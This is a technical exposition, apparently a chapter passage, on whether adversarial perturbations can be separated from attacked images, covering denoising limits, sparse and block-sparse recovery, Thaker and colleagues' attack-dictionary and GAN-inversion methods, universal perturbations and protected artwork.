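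JPEG compression over-denoises images. For a grey image, the encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number, which is called quantisation. The decoder multiplies that number by the step. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, where people notice errors less. With a step of 10 grey levels, three patterns might come out as follows.

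| Clean strength | Perturbation | Received | After JPEG | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | +1 | 24 | 20 | +4 |
| 14 | +2 | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

Three quarters of the first residual comes from the photograph. The second residual has the wrong sign, and the third appears even though nobody attacked that pattern.

When a pattern's clean strengths range widely over many steps, the rounding remainder is about equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, whatever the perturbation was, so it carries almost no information about δ. The useful part of a JPEG residual comes from patterns so weak that they round to zero. The residual then contains all of s + d, and s is small. This probably helps explain why Nicholson and Emanuele could use JPEG residuals to recognise attacks even though the residuals are poor copies of δ. They also tried compressed sensing, which takes a random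 sample of the pixels and rebuilds the image from as few patterns as possible. It has a similar weakness, because the reconstruction leaves out detail that needs many patterns, and that detail ends up in the residual.

Both faults show up in Gong's CIFAR-10 test. A network trained only to minimise pixel differences had the smallest average error, 0.94, but the classifier gave the clean label to just 9.9% of its reconstructions, which suggests that the network left enough of the perturbation behind to keep fooling the classifier. Denoised smoothing got far more labels right, but its average error was 4.50 and it changed the images by much more than the attacker had. In another experiment, Gong's group added only a fraction of each perturbation to the clean image, and denoised smoothing also greatly overestimated what had been added.

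### How accurate denoising can become

A perfect denoiser would solve the problem, so it matters how close a real one can get. Most of the theory concerns white Gaussian noise, whose value at each pixel is drawn independently from a bell curve.

Chatterjee and Milanfar (2010), in *Is Denoising Dead?*, derived a lower bound on the mean squared error. They divided a picture into patches of 11 by 11 pixels and grouped those with similar structure, such as flat areas or edges. For a single component of a patch, in the notation above, their bound amounts to

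1/(m/N + 1/S),

where m is the number of similar patches that the denoiser can draw on. With m = 1 this is SN/(S + N), the error of the simple filter at its best. For noise with an RMS value of 8 grey levels and texture with an RMS value of 24, the error cannot fall below 7.6 grey levels if the patch is unique. With 20 matching patches, it can fall to 1.8.

Chatterjee and Milanfar compared the bound with several leading methods of the time. The methods were already close to it on heavily textured pictures such as grass, but had more room for improvement on smoother ones. At low noise, some room remained even on textured pictures, because most methods "exhibit bias and artifacts". Adversarial budgets fall in this low-noise range, since even 8/255 is well below the noise level of 25 that they used to rank images.

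The bound assumes that a denoiser's average error is a linear function of the clean patch plus a constant, so a denoiser whose error doesn't take that form might beat it. It also treats matching patches as identical, although the matching rule lets them differ by up to 5% of the brightness range per pixel on average, or about 13 grey levels. These differences matter little when the noise is 25 levels, but they can be much larger than a perturbation δ of 2/255, and averaging the patches can then add more error than it removes.

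Levin and Nadler's *Natural Image Denoising* (2011) estimated the limit for denoisers that use only a small window around each pixel and found that the best methods were within about 0.1 dB of it, or roughly 1% in RMS error. A larger window gives the denoiser more information, but Levin, Nadler and colleagues found diminishing returns in *Patch Complexity, Finite Pixel Correlations and Optimal Denoising* (2012). For rare patches, larger windows require far more example images and improve the result only a little. They also concluded that some error would remain for any algorithm, even one with perfect knowledge of the statistics of natural images, because more than one clean image can produce the same noisy one. Extrapolating from their data, they expected that denoisers could still improve, but only modestly.

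Neural networks have since become the standard method, and annual contests at the workshop New Trends in Image Restoration and Enhancement (NTIRE) track their accuracy. Contestants remove Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, using networks of any size. *The Tenth NTIRE 2025 Image Denoising Challenge Report* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists a winning PSNR of 31.20 dB, followed by five teams between 29.80 and 29.95 dB. The winner had trained on an extra 2 million images of its own, and its RMS error was 13% below the runner-up's. *The Third Challenge on Image Denoising at NTIRE 2026* (Paudel, Van Gool and colleagues, 2026) reports a best result of 29.90 dB on test photographs from the same two collections, with the top four teams within 0.03 dB of one another. The 2026 winner, BuptMM, had come third in 2025 with 29.89 dB. Most of the field seems to have levelled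 off, but the 2025 winner's lead suggests that this level is not the limit.

### Would a better denoiser be enough?

The contest winner's reconstruction had a PSNR of 29.90 dB, which means an RMS error of 8.2 grey levels, about the size of a full 8/255 perturbation. But the noise in the contest was six times larger than that, so subtracting the reconstruction from the noisy image would give an estimate of the noise with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to the true noise. Today's denoisers can estimate heavy noise very well because it is much stronger than the detail they get wrong.

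This advantage disappears as the noise weakens. Denoisers make smaller errors on cleaner inputs, but the error of the zero estimate shrinks too. For detail that is not repeated elsewhere in the picture, the lowest possible error is SN/(S + N). As N becomes small compared with S, this approaches N, the error of the zero estimate. To reach a cosine of 0.9 on such a component, the detail must be less than half as strong as the perturbation, which for a 2/255 perturbation means weaker than one grey level.

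Camera noise alone can be strong enough to spoil the estimate. It is part of the clean signal x, which is whatever the file contained before the attack, and it can't be predicted from the rest of the picture. Suppose a denoiser could recover everything in a photograph except its camera noise, which had an RMS value of one grey level. If the perturbation were random too, the cosine between the estimated and true perturbations would be at most 0.89 at 2/255 and 0.71 at 1/255. So for small budgets, even a very good denoiser would leave much of the difficulty.

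All these figures assume that δ behaves like random noise. But an attacker computes δ from the picture and the classifier, which can make it easier or harder to recover than the bounds suggest. Against the weighted-sum classifier described earlier, the strongest L-infinity attack on a given label always moves each value by ε in a direction fixed by the sign of its weight. An analyst who knows the weights, the direction of the attack and ε can subtract that perturbation exactly, except where a pixel was clipped to black or white. Random noise of the same size would leave an unavoidable error. But an attacker can also look for a perturbation that resembles fur or foliage. A denoiser that has learned what photographs look like tends to keep such a perturbation, and the better it has learned this, the more of δ it may keep.

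## When the split into image and perturbation is unique

Without further assumptions, the split is not unique, because the received image x' is the sum of any image z of the same size and the perturbation x' − z. *Learning Generative Models of Structured Signals from Their Superposition Using GANs* (2019) describes separating two signals from their sum as "inherently ill-posed" in general, but possible if both have enough known structure.

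A budget rules out most pairs of image and perturbation. If no value changed by more than ε, the clean image lies in a cube around x' (the L-infinity ball of radius ε). For a 64-by-64 colour image and a budget of 8/255, this still leaves about 17¹²²⁸⁸ images, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and the budget gives no reason to prefer one over another. Choosing the smallest perturbation doesn't help, because the smallest is zero. Knowing the true label doesn't identify the clean image either, because many wrong reconstructions are also given that label, as Gong's second runs of PGD showed.

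Collecting more attacked images doesn't remove the ambiguity. *A Data-Driven Prism* (2025) points out that when an observer only ever sees two sources mixed together, one can always assign the whole mixture to the first and nothing to the second. Separating the two requires a prior from elsewhere, such as clean photographs or knowledge of how attacks work. Even a simple pattern in the perturbations may not be enough to isolate them. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a linear classifier can sort the perturbations in certain altered training sets by class, yet users of those sets can't extract the perturbations directly because they lack the clean data.

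### Two known lines

Suppose a picture has two grey pixels that were equal before the attack, and the attacker always raises the first by some amount and lowers the second by the same amount. If the analyst receives (0.52, 0.48), the clean image must be (0.50, 0.50) and the perturbation (0.02, −0.02). On a graph with one axis per pixel, the clean images lie on one line through the origin and the perturbations lie on another, at right angles to the first.

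The split is unique for any two different lines through the origin. Let u and v be vectors of length 1 along the image line and the perturbation line, with an angle θ between them, so that

x' = au + bv.

The part of x' perpendicular to v comes entirely from the image and has length |a| sin θ. Dividing by sin θ gives a, and subtracting au from x' leaves the perturbation.

The same division magnifies any measurement noise in x'. Noise of length η can change a by up to η/sin θ, which is η at 90 degrees, 2η at 30 degrees and about 11.5η at 5 degrees. Suppose the perturbation line is 5 degrees from the line of equal pixels, and the file format rounds one pixel up and the other down by half a grey level. This shifts both pixels of the estimated image by almost 6 levels, and both entries of the estimated perturbation by about as much in the opposite direction. The two estimates still add up to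 the received image, so the analyst can't detect the error. A photograph that lies slightly off the assumed line causes the same kind of error.

The argument extends to larger images if subspaces replace the lines. A subspace is the set of all images that one can make by scaling and adding a few fixed ones. Suppose the clean images lie in one known subspace and the perturbations in another. If two splits gave the same x', then

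x₁ − x₂ = δ₂ − δ₁,

and this difference would lie in both subspaces. The split is therefore unique if the subspaces share only the zero image. For this, their dimensions must add up to no more than the number of pixel values, and the smallest angle between them sets the worst magnification of noise.

### Sparse images and sparse perturbations

An analyst rarely knows one subspace that contains the clean image. It is more realistic to know a large collection of patterns and assume that any one image uses only a few of them. Researchers call the collection a dictionary and write x = Dc, where each column of D is a pattern and c is a list of coefficients, most of them zero. If the perturbation also has few nonzero entries, the analyst can solve

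minimise ‖c‖₁ + ‖δ‖₁ subject to x' = Dc + δ.

The L1 norm stands in for the number of nonzero entries, which is much harder to minimise. *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008) studies when minimising the L1 norm recovers the true pair exactly. Exact recovery requires a suitable dictionary and enough zeros in both lists.

Exact recovery is possible here because the measurements are redundant. Suppose someone sends the number 5 three times and the number 2 twice, and an attacker may change one of the five measurements. A receiver who gets 5, 5, 5, 2, 3 knows that the first number is 5 but can't tell whether the second is 2 or 3. Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*. If the attacker can change q measurements, two sets of original measurements that could have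 produced the same data can differ in up to 2q places. The receiver can therefore be sure only of what the remaining measurements would determine whichever 2q measurements are removed.

If nothing links the pixels of an image, the analyst has only one source for each value, so an attacker who may change a single pixel leaves every value in doubt. A dictionary supplies the missing redundancy. For clean images in a randomly oriented subspace of n dimensions, Halder's group found that m pixel values, q of them changed, determine the whole image if q is below (m − n)/2 and nothing about it otherwise. With 150,528 values and a subspace of 10,000 dimensions, an image could in theory be recovered after up to 70,263 arbitrary changes.

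Sparse recovery suits L0 attacks, which change few pixels. In *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) assumed that each image is close to a sum of a few wave patterns and that the attacker altered a limited number of pixels. They report successful defences against two L0 attacks on small pictures of digits and clothing, and against adversarial patches on ImageNet photographs.

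### Why a dense perturbation is harder

An FGSM perturbation changes almost every value, so there are hardly any untouched pixels from which to work out the others. Halder's rule does not apply, because it covers only attacks on fewer than half of the measurements. Minimising the L1 norm also favours the wrong perturbations, because among perturbations with the same Euclidean length, the L1 norm is largest when all entries have the same magnitude, as they do in FGSM. At 8/255 on a 224-by-224 photograph, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 12.2 and an L1 norm of 4,722. A perturbation of the same length on a single value would have an L1 norm of 12.2.

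Wright and Ma proved in *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization* (2011) that, in a special model with random errors, L1 minimisation can correct the errors even when almost all measurements are corrupted. But attackers don't choose their changes at random. The guarantee also holds with high probability for a fixed signal but not for all signals at once, so an attacker could look for a case where it fails.

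One can also choose a penalty that suits a dense perturbation. *The achievable performance of convex demixing* (2013) describes an experiment in which every entry of one component was +1 or −1, much like an FGSM perturbation with a known budget. The method separated this component from two sparse ones by minimising an expression that included its L-infinity norm. However, the components had only 200 entries each and were randomly oriented. McCoy and Tropp (2012) also use random orientation in *Sharp recovery bounds for convex demixing, with applications*. This makes the two structures unlikely to resemble each other, whereas an attacker can choose a perturbation that resembles the image.

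For dense errors limited only in Euclidean length, the classical results give stable recovery. Exact recovery means that x̂ = x. Stable recovery means that

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ Cη,

where η is the limit on the perturbation's length and C is a constant. This may be enough to classify the image. For estimating the perturbation it can be worth nothing, because returning x' unchanged already has an error of at most η. The guarantee improves on that baseline only if C is below 1.

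In favourable cases the error is much smaller. Suppose the clean photographs lie in a known subspace of 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528 and the perturbation points in a random direction. If the analyst reconstructs the photograph as the closest image to x' in the subspace, only about 8% of the perturbation's length remains. But if an attacker keeps the whole perturbation inside the subspace, this procedure removes none of it. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, prove guarantees for images that are only approximately sparse, under L0, L2 and L-infinity attacks. They use these guarantees to defend classifiers, for which an approximate image can be good enough.

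### A dictionary of images and a dictionary of attacks

Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, found another way to deal with dense perturbations. They assume that δ is a combination of attacks the analyst has already computed, rather than requiring it to have many zeros.

The first dictionary, D_s, holds clean training images, grouped into one block per class. To explain a picture of a 7, the analyst should need only the block of 7s. If i is the correct class, then

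x = D_s[i] c_s[i],

and the coefficients of all other blocks are zero. Within the block, any number of coefficients may be nonzero.

The second dictionary, D_a, holds perturbations that the analyst has computed by attacking the same classifier on training images. It has one block for each combination of class and attack type, where the types are L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. If the attacker used type j on an image of class i, then

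δ = D_a[i][j] c_a[i][j].

For ten digits and three attack types, there are 10 image blocks and 30 attack blocks. Thaker's group put 200 columns in each, which gives 8,000 unknown coefficients for a digit image of 784 pixels. Many combinations of all 8,000 columns could add up to the same x'. The correct pair of blocks has only 400 columns, so the analyst looks for a solution that uses as few blocks as possible:

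minimise Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂ subject to x' = D_s c_s + D_a c_a.

Each term is the Euclidean length of one block of coefficients. Minimising the sum of these lengths favours solutions with few active blocks. For example, coefficients of 3 and 4 contribute √(3² + 4²) = 5 if they belong to the same block, but 7 if they belong to different ones. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

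In practice, Thaker's group allowed a small mismatch between x' and the sum. Their algorithm starts with no active blocks and adds those that best fit the part of x' not yet accounted for. The final active blocks indicate the class and the attack type, and D_s[i] c_s[i] is the reconstruction of the clean image.

### When the correct blocks win

The method finds the correct class and attack type if the correct blocks offer the cheapest explanation. In symbols, let ĉ be the coefficients with the smallest sum of lengths that use only the correct blocks, and c̃ the corresponding coefficients that use only wrong ones. Thaker and his co-authors prove that recovery succeeds for every image built from the correct blocks if and only if

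‖ĉ_s‖₁,₂ + ‖ĉ_a‖₁,₂ < ‖c̃_s‖₁,₂ + ‖c̃_a‖₁,₂

for every such image, where ‖·‖₁,₂ is the sum of block lengths. They also require the image subspace and the attack subspace of the correct pair not to overlap. If the two do overlap, they argue, one can still recover the class, because each attack block belongs to a class too.

This condition is hard to check image by image, so they derive a sufficient one from angles alone:

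γ(correct columns) < θ(correct subspace, wrong columns).

Here γ, the covering radius, is the largest angle between any direction in the correct subspace and the columns of the correct blocks. It is small if the training images and their perturbations cover the subspace well. θ is the smallest angle between that subspace and the columns of the wrong blocks. Both γ and θ use a version of the angle adapted to blocks. The condition in a second theorem is easier to satisfy because it compares the wrong columns with a much smaller set of points in the subspace. Both conditions depend only on the dictionaries, so an analyst could in principle check them before any attack.

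The theorems guarantee that the correct blocks are found, but not that δ̂ is accurate. If the blocks are correct, the sum matches x' exactly, and the two subspaces share only the zero image, then the earlier argument for two subspaces determines x and δ. If the images fit the dictionary only approximately, how much the misfit is amplified depends on the angle between the subspaces. At an angle of 30 degrees, a misfit half as long as δ could produce an error as long as δ.

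### Can known attacks add up to a new one?

The attack dictionary is only useful if perturbations of training images can be combined into the perturbation of a new image. Thaker and colleagues justify this for networks with ReLU activations. Such a network divides the space of images into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region it computes an ordinary linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Pᵀx + q. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at any image in the region is

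∇ₓL = P∇_f L,

a combination of the columns of P, of which there is one per class. With ten classes, all the gradients in a region lie in a subspace of at most ten dimensions, however many pixels the image has. Gradients at training images in the region lie in the same small subspace, so it is plausible that they can be combined into the gradient at the new image.

The argument works only if the region contains training images. Thaker et al. require one of the same class, and cite evidence that networks can be trained to have large regions. But one image gives only one direction, and with ten classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, spanning all the possible gradients can take nine directions.

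The step from gradients to perturbations leaves a larger gap. A one-step L2 attack is the gradient scaled to length ε, so it stays in the subspace. An L-infinity attack takes the sign of every entry, and the signs of a sum aren't always a linear combination of the signs of its parts. Suppose two training gradients are (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1). Their sum is (1, 1, 2), and its signs are (1, 1, 1). No combination of (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1) gives (1, 1, 1), because the first two entries of any combination have opposite signs or are both zero. The one-step L1 attack has a similar problem, since it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, which may be one that no training attack changed. For these two norms, the case for the dictionary is mostly empirical.

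### Results on faces and digits

Thaker's group tested the method on MNIST digits and on the Extended Yale B collection of photographs of 38 people under different lighting. Earlier work showed that images of one face under varying light lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so the faces suit the theory well. The face classifier they attacked was a small, fully connected ReLU network that correctly classified 96.3% of unaltered images. All the attacks in the table below are versions of PGD.

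The table shows percentages of correct answers. "Attacked network" is the network's accuracy on the altered images, and "reconstruction" is its accuracy on the reconstructed ones.

| Images and budget | Attacked network | Class from blocks | Reconstruction | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, L-infinity 0.02 | 15.1 | 97 | 93 | 52 |
| Faces, L2 0.75 | 4.2 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Faces, L1 15 | 53.7 | 96 | 93 | 39 |
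| Digits, L-infinity 0.3 | 0.03 | 77.3 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| Digits, L2 2 | 44.1 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 46 |
| Digits, L1 10 | 42.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 36.6 |

On faces, the network recognised an average of 91% of the reconstructions when the researchers used the attack dictionary along with the dictionary of clean images, and 2.3% when they used only the clean images. On digits, the block method averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for the best of six networks trained to resist attacks. That network did better against L-infinity attacks, though, with 90.3%.

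Identifying the attack type was harder. For L1 attacks, the method was right only slightly more often than the one time in three expected from guessing among three types. L1 and L2 attacks start from the same gradient, so their blocks may well lie too close together for the angle condition. On digits, the method did better with three attacks that weren't in the dictionary, including Carlini-Wagner, and assigned the correct norm 65.7% of the time. Larger perturbations of the digits made the attack type easier to identify, but they also made it harder to recognise the digit.

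These scores show that the method separated enough of the perturbation to restore most labels, but not how close δ̂ came to δ, because the researchers measured labels and types rather than distances. The budgets for digits were also large, with 0.3 allowing a change of about 76 grey levels. The paper gives the L-infinity budget for faces as 0.02 in its results and 0.1 in its appendix, so it isn't clear how small those perturbations were.

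### Do the assumptions hold for ordinary photographs?

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number of independent ways in which images vary within common collections, and found it to be far lower than the number of pixels. But this number, the intrinsic dimension, can be much smaller than the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the images, as *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) explains with a curved surface in three-dimensional space. Black 64-by-64 pictures with a single white pixel are a more extreme case. Two numbers give the position of the white pixel, yet the 4,096 possible pictures span the whole image space. Moving an object across a photograph has a similar effect.

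Thaker's group had anticipated this objection, arguing that a few nearby training images can approximate a curved set locally, and that the method works on digits, which don't form subspaces either. A year later, in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) called the subspace assumption "unrealistic for complex and high-dimensional datasets". They ran the old method on 100 attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. It gave the correct class for 17% of them and the correct attack type for 37.7%, compared with 10% and 33.3% for guessing.

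The attack dictionary is also less reliable for the networks that people use on photographs. According to the 2023 paper, the dictionary model is valid only for fully connected, locally linear networks, but the CIFAR-10 classifier was a large convolutional network. To compute the dictionary, the analyst needs the attacked classifier, labelled training images and a list of attacks that covers the real one. Researchers have all of these in an experiment, but an analyst who receives one suspicious file may have none of them. The gradients of a substitute classifier may not span the same subspace as those of the attacked one.

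### Replacing the subspaces with a generative model

The 2023 method keeps the attack dictionary but replaces the dictionary of images with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator G of a GAN is a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. Its possible outputs form a curved, low-dimensional set, which fits photographs better than a subspace does. The analyst now solves

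minimise ‖x' − G(z) − D_a c_a‖₂² + λh(c_a),

where h can be the sum of block lengths and λ sets its weight. The algorithm improves z with c_a fixed, then c_a with z fixed, and repeats. Finding the z that produces a given image is called GAN inversion.

For λ = 0, Thaker and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the total squared error in z and c_a by at most a fixed factor below 1, so the estimates approach the true values quickly. The proof assumes that some z* and c_a* reproduce x' exactly and that the generator has smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. It also needs a number μ > 0 such that

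‖∇f‖² ≥ μ²(‖z − z*‖² + ‖c_a − c_a*‖²)

at every point the algorithm visits, where f is the squared mismatch and ∇f is its gradient. This is a strong assumption. At a second exact split, the gradient would be zero while the distance on the right would not, so the inequality rules out meeting such a split on the way. The proof shows how fast the algorithm reaches the true pair when no rival stands in its path, but it doesn't show that the pair is unique.

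Other splits may also fit x' exactly, because the attack dictionary typically has more columns than the image has values. If those columns span the image space, they can make up the difference between x' and any G(z), so every image the generator can produce gives an exact split. Only the penalty h then distinguishes these splits. With the penalty, the theorem guarantees only that the objective approaches its minimum, and the researchers note that the minimum need not be at the true pair. They conjecture that the corresponding inequality for λ = 0 holds in practice. In support, they show that it follows from conditions that earlier work imposed on generators with nearly random weights, and they report positive measured values of μ for small artificial generators.

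The new method did much better than the old one on photographs. The percentages below are averages over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

| Images | Class, subspaces | Class, GAN | Attack type, subspaces | Attack type, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 82.8 | 84.2 | 51.9 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 23.7 | 66.3 | 33.3 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 17 | 78 | 37.7 | 56 |

A better model of the clean images also improved recognition of the attack, as expected if errors in x̂ end up in the estimated perturbation. One exception was the L1 attack on CIFAR-10, where recognition fell from 63% to 44%. Thaker and colleagues suspect that the attack dictionary, which they hadn't changed, was now the weaker part.

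A generative model could also replace the attack dictionary. *Deep generative demixing* (2020) proves that two signals, each from a generative model, can be approximately recovered, but only if random matrices have mixed them. An attacked image is a plain sum, without the random mixing that helps tell the two parts apart. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee for detecting L-infinity perturbations, but not for recovering δ.

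*Bayesian Signal Separation via Plug-and-Play Diffusion-Within-Gibbs Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that samples each source in a mixture in turn, using a diffusion model for each. A diffusion model is a generative model that produces images by removing noise in steps. If the models are perfectly trained, the algorithm draws samples from the exact probability distribution over possible splits. If the samples for an attacked image differed widely, the analyst would know that the file doesn't determine δ. But the method assumes that the sources are independent, and δ depends on x because the attacker computes it from x.

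## Perturbations that resemble image content and perturbations that follow a pattern

Ordinary denoising methods assume that the noise is unrelated to the picture, but an adversarial perturbation δ is related to it. It is usually argued that this makes separation harder, since δ can resemble image content. The relationship can also help an analyst who knows what it is, because it gives information about δ.

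### What dependence on the image changes

Take the simple filter from before, which multiplies one component of the received image by w. The photograph contributes s and the perturbation contributes d, with average squares S and N. Let C be the average of the product sd, which is zero if the two are uncorrelated. The best w is then (S + C)/(S + N + 2C), and the smallest expected squared error is

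(SN − C²)/(S + N + 2C).

In the table, the detail is three times as strong as the perturbation, so S = 9N. The last column gives the error when an analyst wrongly assumes C = 0 and so uses w = 0.9. Doing nothing gives an error of N.

| Correlation of s and d | Best w | Error with the best w | Error with w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.81 | 0.52N | 0.63N |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90N | 0.90N |
| −1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00N | 1.08N |
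| −0.5 | 1.07 | 0.96N | 1.17N |
| −1 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.44N |

At a correlation of −1/3, the perturbation is uncorrelated with the received image, and no filter of this kind can improve on returning x' unchanged. An attacker can achieve this by weakening some of the existing detail while adding something new. At −1, the attack only weakens the detail, to two thirds of its strength. The result looks like an ordinary picture with slightly softer texture, but an analyst who knows what the attack did can recover the photograph exactly by multiplying the detail by 1.5.

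Complete knowledge of the attack changes the count of unknowns as well. If the analyst knows the algorithm A, the classifier f and the budget ε, the equation becomes

x' = x + A(x, f, ε),

and x is the only unknown. A 64-by-64 colour image then gives 12,288 equations in 12,288 unknowns, half as many unknowns as before. The analyst can test any candidate for x by attacking it and checking whether the result is x'.

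More than one candidate original may be consistent with the received image. Suppose an attack raises a pixel by 0.1 if its value is below 0.5 and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise. A received value of 0.5 could then have been 0.4 or 0.6. PGD also often starts from a random point inside the perturbation budget, which restores some of the unknowns that a fixed rule removes.

### Do perturbations look like parts of a picture?

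Work by Ilyas and co-authors in 2019 gives one reason to expect a resemblance. *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, summarises it as finding that large image collections contain brittle features that people can't see but that predict the label well, and that classifiers rely on them. If so, the faint pattern that pushes a photograph of a dog towards "cat" may also occur in real photographs of cats, and a denoiser might keep it. But denoisers also remove much of the faintest detail from clean photographs, so the pattern could equally end up in the residual, along with genuine traces of the same kind.

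Jalwana's group looked for features that people can recognise. They attacked VGG-16, an image network with ordinary ImageNet training, and built a single perturbation to push many different photographs towards one chosen label. At each step, their algorithm averaged the gradients for a batch of 32 photographs, moved the perturbation in that direction, and shrank it to an L2 length of 10 if it was longer. (Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, this is between six and seven grey levels per value.) The first stage ended when the network gave the chosen label an average probability of at least 0.8. The algorithm then repeatedly found the regions that most strongly activated the network's deeper layers, strengthened the perturbation there, and continued.

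Shapes that people could associate with the label gradually appeared. For the label "nail", the perturbation came to contain nail-like patterns.

This supports the argument less than it may seem to. Jalwana and colleagues agree that ordinary perturbations, computed for one image, look like noise to people. They reason that such a perturbation can reflect only the peculiarities of that image, and that the features of the label emerge when the same perturbation has to work on many images. They also repeatedly strengthened selected regions, which must have made the shapes clearer. They cite earlier work that found visible features of the target class in perturbations, but for networks trained to resist attacks.

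So an analyst with one attacked photograph should not expect to find pieces of a shower curtain in the residual. But a perturbation that looks like noise to a person can depend closely on the image, as FGSM's perturbations do.

### Why a frequency filter does not isolate the perturbation

A high-pass filter can miss an adversarial perturbation, even though perturbations often look like fine grain. The filter keeps patterns that repeat many times across the picture and discards coarse ones. If a weighted-sum classifier compares the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture, the strongest L-infinity attack brightens one half by ε and darkens the other by the same amount. The filter discards nearly all of this perturbation and keeps the edges in the photograph. Another weighted-sum classifier might respond to a checkerboard of single pixels, and the strongest attack on it is a checkerboard,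 the finest pattern a picture can hold. The frequencies of δ follow the classifier's weights, which depend on its design and the images it learned from.

Perturbations against real convolutional networks tend towards fine patterns. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Yin and co-authors as showing that these perturbations often concentrate in particular high-frequency regions. But hair, fabric, edges and camera noise occupy those regions too.

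The strength of patterns in a photograph falls roughly in inverse proportion to their frequency. For a rough calculation, suppose a grey 224-by-224 photograph follows this rule exactly, has an RMS contrast of 64 grey levels, and carries an 8/255 perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies. Even among the finest horizontal and vertical patterns, the photograph is still nearly three times as strong as the perturbation, and about 11 times as strong if the perturbation is 2/255. Real photographs are often blurrier than this at the scale of single pixels, which would help the analyst, but filtering alone can't distinguish a sharp photograph from an attacked one.

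### Regular patterns that an estimator can use

Attacks also leave regular patterns that photographs lack. FGSM, for example, shifts pixel values by exactly +ε or −ε. If a cartoon has a flat area of grey level 120, an FGSM perturbation of two levels leaves only the values 118 and 122 there, so an analyst can recover the perturbation in that area by subtracting 120 from each pixel.

A photograph has few flat areas, so the analyst first needs a reconstruction and can then round each entry of the residual to +ε or −ε, whichever is nearer. Suppose the reconstruction has errors of 4/255 that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to δ.

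| Budget | Entries with the right sign | Error before rounding | Error after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 98% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2/255 | 69% | 2.00 | 1.11 |

The errors are relative to the length of δ. At 8/255, rounding the estimate to the two possible values removes 40% of the error. At 2/255, rounding also reduces the error, but the result is still worse than assuming no perturbation, because 31% of the entries have the wrong sign and each is off by 2ε. Knowing the pattern helps most when the estimate is already fairly good.

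Other attacks produce less regular perturbations. L-infinity PGD tends to push many values, but not all, to the edge of the budget, and nothing in the Carlini-Wagner attack favors a particular step size. An analyst who can run an attack can still generate as many pairs of clean and attacked images as they like and train a network to find any regularities.

### One perturbation on many images

The most favourable case for the analyst is a universal perturbation, which the attacker adds unchanged to many images. Suppose the analyst has K such images and computes a residual for each. The residual of image i is δ − eᵢ, where eᵢ is the error of its reconstruction, so the average residual is

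δ − (e₁ + … + e_K)/K.

If the errors are independent and average to zero at each pixel, the RMS error falls by a factor of √K. With reconstruction errors of 4/255 and a perturbation of 2/255, this gives:

| Images | RMS error, in grey levels | Error relative to δ | Cosine with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

With 100 images, the analyst reaches a cosine of 0.98 using a reconstruction one tenth as accurate as a single image would require.

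Averaging can in principle recover δ even without a denoiser, because the average of the received images is the average clean image plus δ. If photographs vary by about 64 grey levels at each pixel, reducing the error to 0.4 levels takes 25,600 images, compared with 100 when a denoiser is used. The analyst would also have to know the average clean image, because averaging doesn't remove patterns that photographs share, such as the sky making the tops of outdoor photographs brighter.

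The same problem limits averaging with a denoiser. Photographs from one camera can share a faint fixed pattern from its sensor, and a denoiser may make similar mistakes on every picture. If the errors at each pixel have a correlation of 0.05 between images, averaging more images can't reduce the RMS error below 0.9 grey levels, or 45% of δ.

A denoiser that always keeps some of δ does less harm. If every reconstruction keeps a quarter of the perturbation, the average residual approaches three quarters of δ, so the analyst knows the pattern but not its strength, which is a single number. The images must line up, however, because cropping or resizing some of them moves the perturbation to different pixels. A fine pattern shifted by one pixel in some images may largely cancel in the average.

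Reusing a perturbation also lets anyone who finds a clean copy of one of the images subtract it from the perturbed version and get δ for all of them, except at pixels that the attack clipped to black or white. Most attacks avoid this by computing a new perturbation for each image. Averaging the residuals from those images recovers only what the perturbations have in common, if anything.

### Protected artwork as a test

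Glaze and Nightshade, two programs from the University of Chicago, add such perturbations to artwork to interfere with image generators that train on it without permission. Artists run the programs on their pictures before publishing them. Here the artist adds δ, and someone who wants to train on the clean artwork tries to remove it. According to the project page of LightShed, a method for removing these protections, people have downloaded the two programs more than 8.8 million times.

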